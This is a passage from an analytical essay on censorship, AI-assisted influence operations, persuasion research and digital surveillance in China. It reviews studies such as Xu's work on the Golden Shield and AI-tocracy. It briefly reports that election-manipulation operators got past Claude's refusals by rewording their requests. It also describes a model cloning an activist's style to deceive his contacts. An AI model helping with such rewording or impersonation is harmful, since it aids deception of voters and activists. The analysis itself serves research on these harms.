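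Even hundreds of millions of posts are a small part of Chinese social media. King and colleagues estimate that about half of the 448 million went on government websites, which leaves 212 million among some 80 billion posts on commercial sites, or about one in 380. (They give one in 178, which seems to include the posts on government sites.) Readers would hardly notice the posts if they were spread evenly through the year, so their timing matters a lot. The researchers could not measure how much the posts distracted anyone.

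Roberts fitted this tactic into a wider account of censorship in her book *Censored* (2018). She describes three methods. Fear deters people from speaking or reading, flooding distracts them with other content, and friction makes information harder to get. Blocking a website, for example, creates friction. Chinese users can get around the block with a virtual private network, software that routes their traffic through another country, but finding one that works takes time and often money, which Roberts compares to a tax.

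Small obstacles to reaching political news can work because most people aren't looking very hard for it. If a page won't load, they read something else and may never realise that a censor was involved. The people who get past the obstacles tend to be the most determined, and they end up knowing things their neighbours have never heard of. Small obstacles can therefore isolate dissenters without arrests. They work less well in a crisis, when ordinary people want news badly enough to get around them.

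### Cheap writing and scarce readers

The officials in Zhanggong wrote their posts themselves. A large language model could do most of that work, and some propagandists already use one this way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that the AI developer found among the users of its model, Claude. In Bangladesh, a single operator ran a program that produced 15 headlines and three invented news stories at a time, all attacking opponents of the ousted Awami League. A French advertising agency set up about 70 fake news sites with invented journalists and published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages.

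The case most like COINTELPRO involved a technology company in Istanbul that sold a platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia. The platform combined about 1,000 fake accounts with dossiers of invented allegations against an opposition politician and civil-society groups. Claude refused some of the operators' requests, in one case after identifying a dossier as material for political defamation, but the operators reworded them and continued.

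Most of the content in the nine cases drew little or no genuine engagement, and very few real people seem to have read it. Anthropic rates operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one, for content that stays within a single community on a single platform, to six. The French and Malaysian operations both scored two. A Kenyan operation, which produced batches of exactly 50 tweets meant to look spontaneous, scored one. A Russian operation in the Central African Republic scored four because it broadcast every day through a local radio station. Content reached the widest audiences where state media distributed it.

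A government that controls radio and television already has an audience, so it can benefit from AI immediately, mostly by spending less on writers. An outsider can use AI to produce plenty of articles but still has to find readers.

Anthropic may be underestimating the reach of these operations. It could see what people asked Claude to write, but not most of what happened afterwards or what anyone did with a different model. It also banned some operators before they had built an audience. Because Anthropic polices its own product, it has some interest in reporting that it caught people early.

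GoLaxy, a company in Beijing, seems to have tried to overcome the shortage of readers by targeting people individually. In August 2025, Benson and Goldstein drew attention to several hundred pages of its internal documents, which describe a system that gathers social media data, builds profiles of particular people, and writes messages for fake personas to send to those people. The company had compiled profiles of 117 members of the US Congress. GoLaxy has denied building a bot network or a tool for psychological profiling. Like the leaked Geedge files, the documents show what the company hoped to sell, but not whether its messages changed anyone's mind.

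### Fourteen minutes with a chatbot

An AI system can be very persuasive once it has someone's attention. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and nobody told the participants whether their partner was an AI or a human. The researchers compared the results with those of a control group that had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

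Randomly chosen members of the public moved people's ratings by 4.7 points more than the control conversation did, and elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8.3 points more. AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points, although the debaters had helped choose the topics, had done about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The debaters then spent eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place, but their results did not improve significantly. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the various groups of human persuaders.

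AI seems to have won because it said much more than the debaters. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Without those limits, it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the false claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as the true ones. Participants could barely tell when a partner's claims were inaccurate, which would help a government spread lies about an opponent.

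In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of their £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, professional canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and AI raised them by 21.3 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect on attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect on attitudes, and they detected no effect on a new decision about donating.

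If a government persuaded 1 per cent of a country's adults to hold one such conversation, and each of them moved by 12.9 points, average opinion among adults would move by about 0.13 points. Some months later, the remaining shift would be about 0.02 points. Repeated conversations might sustain the effect, but the experiments did not test that.

Hundreds of millions of people already use chatbots every week, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that whoever supplies the most persuasive systems could decide which positions those systems argue for. A government that controlled the chatbot people use for homework and recipes would not have to recruit an audience, and it could repeatedly reach far more than 1 per cent of adults.

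It is uncertain how well this would work under a dictatorship. The participants were paid volunteers in Britain, with no reason to fear the person or machine they were talking to. Someone who suspects that a chatbot reports to the police might only pretend to agree with it. The experiments also concerned policies and a charity, and persuading someone to support a housing policy is rather different from persuading her that a close friend is an informer.

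### A very small audience

Discrediting someone may not require a large audience. One of the more worrying operations in Anthropic's chapter scored only two on the Breakout Scale. People linked to the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition movement, had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and copy his style. They used it to hold live political conversations with his contacts inside Iran who, as far as Anthropic knows, did not know an AI was involved. The operators also compiled psychological profiles of dozens of people from about 52,000 archived messages and sent an invented news headline to more than 30 contacts at once.

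A secret police force could use the same method the FBI used against Albertson with its forged papers. It might send a dozen activists a message, in the style of someone they trust, that hints at who has been talking to the police. Such an operation would rank near the bottom of the Breakout Scale, which measures how widely content spreads, because the message would only have to reach twelve people. To imitate a member of a group, a Stasi officer first had to learn the group's jokes and grudges, usually from an informer. With enough stolen messages, a language model can learn much of that by itself.

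Activists can defend themselves by meeting in person or by asking a question that only the real friend could answer. But if they have to do this for every message, the police have already made it harder for them to organise. The danger is plausible, but none of the nine cases shows a group breaking up because of a cloned account.

### If people find out

Secret manipulation can backfire when it becomes public. In 1971 burglars stole files from an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and sent them to newspapers, and congressional investigations followed. Marx reports that by 1975 the long expansion of political surveillance had stopped, and officials were destroying dossiers and closing or shrinking intelligence units. He argues that exposure can damage a government's credibility and create sympathy for its targets. Even without exposure, government attention may convince activists that they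 are a threat and that their work matters.

That reversal depended on newspapers that would print the files and a Congress that would investigate, and China has neither. When an early version of King and colleagues' article appeared, a state-owned newspaper responded with an editorial. The researchers read it as a rare admission that the 50-cent party exists, but no official had to answer for the operation in court or before an independent parliament.

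The practice may still hurt the Chinese government, because readers who know that it fakes support also dismiss some of the people who actually support it. King and colleagues examined 128 posts by people whom other users had accused of belonging to the 50-cent party. About 65 per cent of these posts taunted foreign countries or argued about controversial issues, which the real 50-cent posts almost never did. Many of the accused were therefore probably sincere.

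Dissenters can face the same suspicion when critics call them bots or foreign agents. If strangers can't tell whether the person writing to them is real, this may help a ruler who mainly wants to keep them from organising. But losing trust in what they read also makes people less likely to believe official information, which hurts a ruler who needs them to believe it, for example during an epidemic.

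## Does better surveillance lead rulers to buy off more people, or fewer?

Police can jail, smear or isolate only so many people, and a ruler also has to stop everyone else from joining the opposition. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), the political scientist Xu Xu argues that a ruler who can identify his opponents will repress them and spend less on everyone else. This is nearly the reverse of the claim that technology favours small ruling groups by making it easier for them to buy people's compliance.

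### Paying everyone because you can't see anyone

A ruler can offer general benefits, such as clean water or economic growth, which reach everybody whether or not they support him, or targeted benefits, such as a job or a cash payment for a chosen person. Xu argues that most stable dictatorships rely on general benefits and targeted repression, because the alternatives work badly.

Repressing whole populations damages the economy, may bring foreign sanctions and can provoke the uprising it was meant to prevent. Buying mass support with targeted benefits costs more with every person the ruler pays. Neither side has much reason to trust the deal, because the ruler may stop paying once the danger has passed and an opponent may take the money and organise a protest anyway. People who get nothing may also resent those who are paid. The most determined opponents, whom Xu calls radicals, would probably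 demand far more than it costs to imprison them.

The ruler's choice between general benefits and targeted repression depends on how much he knows about people's opinions. A successful protest needs radicals to organise it and moderates to join in. Removing the radicals would cost less than providing general benefits, but people hide their opinions from a repressive government, so he can't tell who the radicals are. He therefore tries to win over the moderates by paying for benefits that everyone gets. The radicals stay hostile, but they have trouble finding anyone to join them. Once surveillance gives the ruler a good enough chance of finding the radicals, he can jail or intimidate them and has less reason to please the moderates.

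Xu adds that the ruler has a reason to keep most of this repression quiet, since people who saw arrests would learn to hide their views again. He limits the theory to stable dictatorships that don't depend on oil or similar income, because a government with plenty of oil money can afford to be generous to many people at once.

Other scholars, including Seva Gunitsky, had instead emphasised that governments can use surveillance to learn what people are unhappy about and adjust their policies. If that were the main use, welfare spending should rise where surveillance reveals discontent.

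### An invented country of 100 people

A hypothetical example illustrates the saving. Suppose a country has 10 radicals, 20 waverers who would join a protest if it looked likely to succeed, and 70 conformists who would join only if nearly everyone else had.

A ruler who can't tell radicals, waverers and conformists apart gives all 100 people benefits worth 1 each, at a total cost of 100. A ruler who can tell them apart represses the 10 radicals at a cost of 4 each and gives the 20 waverers benefits worth 1 each, which reduces the total to 60. The waverers get the same benefits as before, but the 70 conformists now get nothing.

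The saving shrinks if the list of radicals contains mistakes. The table shows what happens if the ruler represses everyone on a list that includes all 10 radicals. Its two accuracy figures come from the earlier example of the 10,000 organisers.

| What the ruler knows | People repressed | Cost of repression | Cost of benefits | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about individuals | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
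| Exactly who the radicals are | 10 | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| A list with 62% of names right | 16 | 64 | 20 | 84 |
| A list with 38% of names right | 26 | 104 | 20 | 124 |

If half the names are wrong, the ruler has to repress 20 people and saves nothing. Even these totals make his position look better than it is, because they leave out the anger of harmless people the police have punished and of conformists who have lost their benefits. Some of the 70 might become waverers after losing a clinic or a pension.

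This is a reason to doubt that modern rulers buy off the conformists. In the example, the ruler gave the conformists something only because he couldn't distinguish them from more dangerous people. Once he can, he has no reason to give them anything, because they will comply anyway.

The example also allows for targeted benefits. If technology can identify 10 radicals, it may also be able to identify the 20 people most worth paying, so a ruler with good surveillance might buy off fewer people but choose them more carefully. The payments to waverers are an addition to Xu's theory, and he thinks rulers seldom use individual handouts to win mass support.

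### The Golden Shield

Xu tested the theory on China's Golden Shield Project, a surveillance system that the Ministry of Public Security proposed in 1998. Its first phase gave local police population databases, tools for monitoring websites, and identity-card scanners in places such as hotels, internet cafés and railway stations. The system alerts local police when a blacklisted petitioner (a person who takes complaints to higher authorities) books a ticket to Beijing, and the police send officers to stop the journey. The second phase added street cameras, partly through the 3111 Initiative.

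Counties got the system at different times, so Xu could use a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose a county with the system raises its police budget from 60 to 90 million yuan over a few years, while a county without it goes from 40 to 60 million. The first budget grew by 10 million more than the second, and the method attributes that 10 million to the system. The counties can start with different budgets, but the method assumes that both budgets would have grown by the same amount if neither county had received the system. Nobody can observe this directly, so researchers usually check whether the two groups of counties were moving in parallel beforehand, and Xu found that they roughly were.

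For the first phase, Xu used the budgets of about 2,860 counties from 1994 to 2007. In 2006 the ministry gave awards to about 40 prefectures, the tier of government above counties, for completing the system. Xu took the awards as a sign that these prefectures had finished by 2005 and that the other 280 had not. Counties in the award-winning prefectures then spent 11.6 per cent more on police, prosecutors and courts than he would have predicted from counties in the other prefectures. When he allowed for each county's spending in the previous year, the estimate fell to 3.6 per cent. He treats these figures as upper and lower bounds.

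A bigger police budget may pay for fighting ordinary crime, so Xu also counted political prisoners. He used 4,531 detentions between 2006 and 2017 from a database kept by a US government commission on China, and compared counties before and after they completed a camera pilot. The pilot counties detained about 0.1 more people a year than the others. The average county detained 0.13 a year, so this is a large relative increase, but it amounts to roughly one extra recorded prisoner per county every ten years. The increase remained when he left out Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, and also when he left out arrests for online activity, which might have risen because police could read more of what people wrote. By 2017 the pilot counties and the others were detaining people at similar rates. Xu suggests that police may have already arrested most of the dissenters, or that people may have learned to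 hide, but his data can't distinguish between these explanations.

Spending on general benefits moved in the direction he predicted. After the first phase, counties with the system spent about 29 million yuan a year more on security, about 31 million less on welfare and about 10 million less on agriculture than they would have without it. Education spending showed no clear change. Welfare budgets in these counties still grew, but more slowly than in the others.

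The camera pilots give weaker support. Pilot counties had 2.4 per cent fewer hospital beds and grew 4.7 per cent less grain than expected from the comparison, but the number of welfare centres and schoolchildren did not detectably change. Xu uses grain output as a stand-in for state support to farmers, and argues that city cameras are unlikely to have made that support more efficient. But counties that win camera pilots may also be building over their fields, which would shrink the harvest regardless of surveillance.

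Another possible explanation is that counties spent so much on policing that they had less left for welfare. Xu replies that benefits fell by about 60 per cent more than security spending rose, so officials weren't just moving money from one budget to another. That figure includes a fall in education spending too small to distinguish from no change. Without education the gap is about 40 per cent, and the fall in welfare spending alone could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 54 million yuan. A tight budget could therefore still explain the cuts. The central government paid for most of the Golden Shield, but ChinaFile's *Budgeting for Surveillance* describes local governments struggling with underfunded surveillance orders from the centre. A feasibility study for Shawan county, in Xinjiang, proposed saving money by putting street lights on the camera posts.

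Xu's evidence that surveillance increased targeted repression is better than his evidence that it reduced general benefits, and the spending data cover only two years after the first phase ended. Still, welfare spending grew more slowly in counties with the system, when it should have grown faster if surveillance had led officials to buy off the majority.

Xu concedes that he can't rule out a shift towards targeted benefits. His measure of welfare adds together pensions, insurance and subsistence allowances, so it could fall even if officials were giving more to a few chosen people.

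### Welfare for suspects

Some Chinese officials did this with subsistence allowances. The *dibao* programme pays cash to households whose income falls below a line set by local governments. Vortherms (2022), in a review of Jennifer Pan's book *Welfare for Autocrats*, describes how officials turned it into a means of control. After demonstrations by the Falun Gong spiritual movement alarmed the Communist Party in 1999, the party's concern with social order spread into policies that had served other purposes. Local officials began enrolling people in *dibao* from "targeted populations", the Chinese term for residents the state considers likely to make trouble.

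Pan calls the result "repressive assistance". The payments give officials a reason to keep in contact with a suspect and give the suspect something to lose. She interviewed more than a hundred officials and recipients in four provinces, surveyed 100 neighbourhoods in four cities, and used a national survey of city residents. She found that people in the targeted populations were more likely to get help than equally poor people outside them. Poor people who pose no threat can easily miss out. A 2012 study by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, cited by the South China Morning Post, found that only 20 to 30 per cent of entitled households received dibao.

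This is targeted co-optation, but it rewards people the state suspects. A poor conformist is less likely to get dibao than an equally poor neighbour with a record of protest. In the invented country, dibao money would go to the waverers and perhaps some radicals, while the 70 conformists would get little, as Xu's theory also predicts.

It is less clear whether the payments work. Pan's chapter *Repressing with Social Assistance* reports that they deter some specific activities but may not reduce protest and similar activity on average among targeted populations. According to the USC US-China Institute's *Jennifer Pan on China's Welfare Program for the Urban Poor*, she also thinks that using dibao this way damages the government's reputation for competence and can set off unrest among people who don't get the money. Xu gave this kind of resentment as a reason rulers avoid targeted benefits.

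Pan's work doesn't show that digital surveillance leads to more of these payments. Officials started using dibao this way around the turn of the century, and neighbourhood staff did much of the watching in person. The Golden Shield includes a database of residents whom the police consider a threat to stability, and a local official could in principle use it to decide who gets dibao. Neither Xu nor Pan settles whether officials do so.

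Governments can also take benefits away from chosen people. In 2004 Hugo Chávez's government in Venezuela identified several million voters who had tried to remove him from office, and distributed their names throughout the bureaucracy in an easy-to-use program called Maisanta, which was little more than a searchable list. Xu cites research by Chang-Tai Hsieh and colleagues, who found that these voters' earnings then fell by 5 per cent and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points. The list may also have led conformists to avoid doing anything that would put them on a future one, without the government paying them anything.

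China's social credit schemes are poor evidence that technology can target rewards accurately, or that such rewards win political compliance. The schemes include blacklists for people who don't pay their debts and "redlists" for people who do things like volunteering. But they are a patchwork of separate local and commercial systems, partly run by hand, with little ability to combine everything the state knows about a person.

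The Chinese government also still tries to please larger groups. MERICS (2025), a German research institute on China, describes a model of local government that combines digital surveillance with services delivered by the party. State-owned firms also provide jobs in response to unrest, according to *The Domestic Political Economy of China's Foreign Aid*, probably because someone with a job has more to lose by protesting. To use jobs this way, a ruler needs to know which town is restless, but not what any particular resident thinks. Xu's theory allows for such benefits to whole places or occupations, and predicts that the ruler will rely on them less as he learns more about individuals.

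### How much conformists mind being watched

A ruler who spends less on conformists takes a bigger risk if they also resent his surveillance. Chinese citizens seem to accept some kinds of surveillance readily. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, asked 2,133 internet users in China to rate four kinds from 1, strongly oppose, to 4, strongly support. Street cameras scored about 3.35, cameras in residential compounds about 3.30, and tracking people's locations through their phones about 2.7. Analysing what people do on their phones, including their messages and searches, scored about 2.2, which is on the opposing side of the scale.

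Everyone in the experiment first read about the benefits of surveillance, such as catching criminals and tracing covid infections. Randomly chosen groups also read that the state uses surveillance to monitor citizens' daily activities, to suppress people it sees as threats, or both. The examples came from Chinese state media. In one, officials had used covid health codes to stop people from withdrawing their money from banks. People who read about both uses rated street cameras about 4 per cent lower and phone analysis about 13 per cent lower than people who had read only about the benefits.

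Most people in the experiment therefore still supported street cameras after learning that the government uses them against its critics. One reason may be that cameras make them feel safer. *Surveillance cameras boost locals' sense of safety*, from Oxford's Department of Sociology, reports that cameras have this effect on local residents in China, but on migrants only if they have strong social ties. So for many conformists, cameras may themselves be a general benefit, and might partly make up for the welfare they lose.

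The participants were mostly under 40, and they may have told the researchers what seemed safe to say. Chen and Zhan adjusted for how often each person answered "don't know" to political questions, and their results hardly changed. That adjustment can account for people who dodge questions, but not for people who lie. Real support for the cameras could well be lower than 3.35.

Disapproving of surveillance on a questionnaire is also very different from resisting it. When Chen and Zhan interviewed police in a southern Chinese city in 2022, officers said phone location data was their favourite surveillance tool because it was convenient and accurate, so public discomfort had evidently not stopped them from using it. In a separate paper, *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?* (2025), Chen and Zhan argue that pervasive monitoring makes people follow everyday rules more closely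 at first, but that the effect fades as they get used to being watched and reconsider the risk of getting caught.

### A camera or a classmate

People may object less to being watched by a machine than by a person. In *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences*, Xu describes an experiment with 539 students at two Chinese universities in March 2019. The participants filled in paper questionnaires about an imaginary dispute in which a university moves students from a new dormitory to a run-down one and refuses to refund the difference in rent. The students in the dispute discuss complaining online to the Ministry of Education, and anyone who joins risks interrogation and a mark on their record.

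Some students then read that the university was using student informers. Others read that it was monitoring people digitally, and a control group read that it didn't know who was taking part. Xu's main results come from 353 students who answered the same questions before and after reading this.

| Outcome | Effect of informers | Effect of digital surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in other students (0 to 10, average 6.1) | −1.4 | −0.6 |
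| Approval of the university (0 to 10, average 5.2) | −1.4 | No clear effect |
| Share of other students expected to join (average 43.7%) | −17.9 points | −15.8 points |
| Own willingness to join (1 to 4, average 2.3) | No clear effect | −0.28 |

Digital surveillance damaged trust and the university's standing much less than informers did, but it discouraged protest at least as well. It seems to have worked by changing how many others students expected to take part. In Granovetter's terms, a student with a threshold of 40 per cent of the residence would join if she expected 44 per cent to take part, but not if she expected 28 per cent.

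The gap between informers and digital surveillance may be partly due to the wording. The passage about informers mentioned betrayal and trading secrets for personal gain, which would put off most readers whether or not they cared that a human was involved. A passage about software engineers reading students' private messages for a bonus might have put them off too. The complaint was also made online, where software can monitor it more easily than a roommate can.

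Xu looked for the same pattern outside the classroom in a national survey of nearly 11,000 people. The survey was under way in August 2015 when explosions at the port of Tianjin killed 173 people, after which the government sharply increased online surveillance and censorship. People who answered after the explosions felt less free to speak or to petition the government, but they trusted one another as much as before. Because the disaster, the censorship and the surveillance came at once, the survey can't isolate the effect of the surveillance.

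Evidence from East Germany supports the part of Xu's argument about informers. In the 1980s, about one per cent of the population secretly informed for the Stasi. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) measures how this affected people after the regime was gone. The Stasi's district offices decided how heavily to recruit informers, while the central government in Berlin ran almost everything else. Neighbouring counties on either side of a district border therefore had the same laws and economic policies but often quite different numbers of informers, so the paper compares counties along these borders.

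They found that after reunification, people in areas that had had a higher density of informers trusted strangers less, took less interest in politics and were less likely to work for themselves. An increase in informer density of one standard deviation, a little more than a third of the average, lowered trust modestly, by a tenth of a standard deviation. It also lowered monthly income by 84 euros and raised the share of time people spent unemployed by 1.4 percentage points.

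Distrust may help a ruler keep his opponents apart, but it also makes the country poorer, which leaves him less tax revenue to spend on benefits of any kind. If Xu is right that digital surveillance deters people without making them distrust their neighbours, a ruler who switches to it avoids much of that loss. He also needs less welfare to offset resentment.

Lichter and colleagues compared places with more and fewer informers, so their results can't show what cameras would do. China still uses people as well as cameras to watch neighbourhoods. Just Tech's *Under Watchful Eyes* lists several of their jobs, including "grid officers", monitors of community opinion, and staff who oversee former prisoners and people who have protested. Residents who no longer notice the cameras may still know which neighbour reports on them.

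## Has digital surveillance reduced protest and kept autocrats in power?

In Xu's classroom experiment, students who read about digital monitoring became less willing to join a complaint. If real surveillance has the same effect, protests should become rarer where governments buy more of it. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) looked for this effect across China and described their results as the first direct evidence on the political consequences of AI.

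### Police buy facial recognition after unrest

Beraja and colleagues needed lists of unrest and of police purchases. For unrest, they used GDELT, a database whose software identifies events in news reports from around the world. It contained 9,267 events of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, classified as protests, demands (such as for a change of policy) or threats (such as to boycott something).

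To measure purchases, the researchers searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for the names of 7,837 Chinese firms that make facial recognition systems. Police forces and other public security agencies signed 28,023 contracts with these firms. In one contract, from August 2018, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

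Public security agencies bought more facial recognition after unrest. An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity typically varies) in a prefecture's unrest, or about 18 extra events, led to about 0.7 extra contracts in the next quarter, or 0.20 standard deviations. The average was 1.7 contracts a quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher just before the unrest, so police seem to have been reacting to it.

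A booming city might have both more unrest and more money for police software, even if neither caused the other. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked for unrest that depended partly on the weather, which police can't control. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm can affect whether anyone protests locally. The researchers took 18 weather measurements, such as rain, wind and visibility, and used a statistical procedure to pick the combinations that best predicted local unrest. The procedure relied most on the combination of thunder and unrest elsewhere on the same day.

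Unrest that the weather could predict also led police to buy more, by 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. Police clearly buy more after unrest, but the size of the increase is less certain because the procedure splits the data at random and the estimate varies with the split. When the researchers repeated it with 100 different splits, the median estimate was 0.24.

*Protest and repression in China's digital surveillance state* (Rothschild 2024) supports this finding with different data. It compared local surveillance contracts with protests that other researchers had identified from social media posts. Local governments spent more on digital surveillance where there was a lot of protest, and considerably more where protests were violent. The protesters' demands made no significant difference. Officials therefore seem to buy these systems to deal with disorder in general, including disorder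 by people who don't oppose the Communist Party.

### How much less unrest?

Finding out whether the systems work is harder. Police buy them where trouble is common, so prefectures with the most facial recognition could have more unrest than others even if it works well. Beraja and colleagues asked more narrowly whether, when the weather makes unrest likely, less of it breaks out in prefectures that have already bought more facial recognition.

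Their model is, in simplified form:

unrest = *a* × AI + *b* × weather + *c* × (AI × weather)

AI is the stock of facial recognition that public security agencies had bought by the previous quarter. Weather is the amount of unrest predicted from the weather. The full model also accounts for permanent differences between prefectures and for anything that affects the whole country in the same quarter. With everything measured in standard deviations from the average, the estimates are −0.008 for *a*, 0.92 for *b* and −0.23 for *c*. Because *c* is about a quarter the size of *b* and has the opposite sign, one extra standard deviation of facial recognition removes about a quarter of the weather's effect.

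The table converts these estimates into events per quarter, for a prefecture that would otherwise have the average number.

| Weather | Average stock of facial recognition | One standard deviation more |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| One standard deviation more favourable to unrest | 19.4 | 15.0 |

Facial recognition cuts unrest by roughly a quarter only in the bottom row of the table. In average weather the difference is about 0.15 events, or 6 per cent, and once the researchers control for local income, population and government revenue, they can't distinguish it from zero. The model may understate the average benefit to the police because it assumes straight-line relationships, which make facial recognition appear to increase unrest in unfavourable weather, though that increase isn't statistically significant. The study provides evidence that facial recognition limits flare-ups,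 but little evidence that it reduces the total amount of unrest.

The estimate for flare-ups is also imprecise. With all the controls included, the true reduction in the weather's effect could plausibly be from 2 to 54 per cent.

Two other results make it more believable that facial recognition was responsible. AI bought by agencies outside public security, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference to unrest. Where police bought both high-resolution cameras and facial recognition, the weather's effect on unrest fell by more than half, while cameras alone did not reduce it. This is what we would expect if police need cameras to capture faces and software to identify them.

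The purchases also helped the firms that made the technology. In the two years after a firm won its first security contract from a prefecture with recent unrest, it produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, about half of them for commercial customers. Such firms were also more likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues conclude that AI and China's government can strengthen each other, but they don't think AI is "(yet)" the main source of the country's political stability.

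### Protests that never reach the news

A database of news reports misses unreported protests. This matters little if the news always misses the same share of protests in a given prefecture, because the study compares each prefecture with itself over time, but it can distort the results if reporting changes when the police buy new technology. Suppose a city has 20 protests every year. If journalists report ten of them before the police install facial recognition but only seven afterwards, because witnesses have become afraid to talk, the database will show a fall of 30 per cent even though the number of protests has not changed.

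Beraja and colleagues give three reasons to trust the counts. Chinese censors have generally allowed news of local unrest, the numbers are close to those from other sources such as Radio Free Asia, and the results are similar for protests, demands and threats, which censors would probably treat differently. These reasons are a good answer to the worry about censors but are less convincing about frightened witnesses, who might not report protests, demands or threats.

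The counts also treat a small picket and a march of thousands as one event each. Going by the averages in the paper, only about a quarter of the events counted as "unrest" in the headline finding were protests, while 45 per cent were threats. The results still hold for protests separately.

### What else the police were doing

Extra police hiring at the same time probably doesn't explain the effect attributed to facial recognition, though it is the most obvious alternative. Police departments hired fewer people in the year after buying facial recognition, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. When Beraja and colleagues included police hiring in their model, the estimated effect of facial recognition hardly changed.

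But a police force can do more without hiring anyone. Xu found that counties with the Golden Shield spent more on police, prosecutors and courts. Beijing was also funding a national camera campaign, Project Sharp Eyes, in the same years. According to ChinaFile, the central government gave the project 3.1 billion yuan between 2015 and the end of 2017, and under its plan for 2016 to 2020, 250 model cities were expected to contribute 10 billion yuan. A model city might have received cameras, software and a new patrol system together. The study's model controls for a campaign that affects every prefecture equally, but not for one that favours some prefectures.

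Chinese cities employ grid workers, who each keep watch over a set of households and settle disputes. These workers have often shirked, and their superiors used to have little way of knowing. *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026), from Brown University's Population Studies and Training Center, summarises research by the sociologist Han Zhang on how cities dealt with this. Grid workers now carry phones that track their movements, and they have to upload live photographs to prove they are on patrol. Using 51,611 government contracts, Zhang and his team found that protests became less common in cities that monitored grid workers this way.

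Zhang argues that monitoring the public and supervising the people who do the monitoring can each reduce protest on its own. If so, both studies could be right. But if the same prefectures tended to buy both systems at about the same time, and a study measures only one, the estimated effect of that system may include the effect of the other. The categories could also overlap. Beraja and colleagues count contracts from "stability maintenance" offices and digital urban management units as public security contracts, and those offices might well buy software for supervising grid workers.

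Rothschild makes the related criticism that these categories of agency are much too broad for measuring surveillance, because many of their contracts are for office supplies, building work or hiring assistants. Beraja and colleagues avoid most of this problem by counting only contracts with facial recognition firms. However, their list of firms includes hardware makers such as Hikvision, so some of the 28,023 contracts may have been for ordinary equipment.

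### Cameras, software and people with armbands

Newer studies of China use better measurements, but their findings about cameras don't fully agree. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, describes earlier findings as inconsistent and attributes this partly to researchers treating all digital surveillance as one thing. It uses image-recognition software to find cameras in 8.2 million street-view pictures and compares their locations with 136,330 protests, a far larger collection than GDELT's.

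Cities with facial recognition had fewer protests, especially if they also had many cameras. The number of cameras alone had no reliable effect on a city's total number of protests. In the most heavily watched places, protests were rarer within 200 metres of the cameras, but some seemed to have moved to areas 200 to 400 metres away. Counting protests in a single square could therefore overstate the cameras' effect, because some protests may only have moved nearby.

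These results match *AI-tocracy* in finding that facial recognition goes with less protest and that cameras add to its effect. They don't independently replicate its weather test. A city that buys facial recognition may differ from other cities in many ways that also affect protest.

Zhaowen Guo found, in research she describes in Just Tech, that cameras and human agents, such as the grid workers, both reduced the number of protests. But only the agents made residents' complaints less likely to grow into unrest. Many neighbourhoods give each agent a monthly score out of ten. An agent who skips visits to people the state considers a threat loses one point, while one who fails to settle complaints and prevent collective action loses two to five. Agents also know the residents, so they can reassure one person and threaten another, which a camera can't do.

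### Results from before 2021

The contracts in *AI-tocracy* end in 2019 and the unrest data end in 2020. The police were buying facial recognition systems, which work best on people who have already shown up somewhere. A system that reads private messages to guess who might organise a protest has different weaknesses, including the self-censorship that Yang studied. Newer AI could be more effective than facial recognition or less effective, and we can't tell which from these data.

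Two years after the data end, China's protests against zero-covid were its largest street demonstrations since 1989, according to The Record's *China’s tech weapons roll in to quell demonstrations, identify protesters*. They followed years of heavy spending on surveillance. According to ChinaFile, the number of Chinese procurement notices for surveillance grew by nearly 1,900 per cent between 2010 and 2019, and a third of all counties bought surveillance equipment in 2019 alone.

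This is compatible with *AI-tocracy*, which found a partial reduction in fairly routine unrest. Zero-covid angered people across the country at the same time, and estimates from ordinary years don't cover such a shock. The Record reports that the authorities then used censorship, location tracking and facial recognition to end the protests. Surveillance seems to have been much more useful for stopping these protests than for preventing them, which may matter a great deal to a ruler whom one successful large protest could bring down.

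### Comparing dictatorships

China is unusually rich and well organised for a dictatorship, so the results may not apply elsewhere. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) compared dictatorships around the world between 2001 and 2017.

The study's index of digital repression combines experts' ratings of how far a government censors, monitors and shuts down social media, filters and shuts down the internet, and replaces foreign social media with platforms it controls. A separate index measures governments' technical ability to do these things. Some governments, such as Eritrea's, repress more than their ability would suggest, probably because switching off the internet takes little skill.

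Only one of the six ratings concerns surveillance, and none concerns cameras or facial recognition, so the study tests whether a government benefits from controlling the internet in general. A government that blocks Facebook for a month could get a higher score without learning anything about its citizens.

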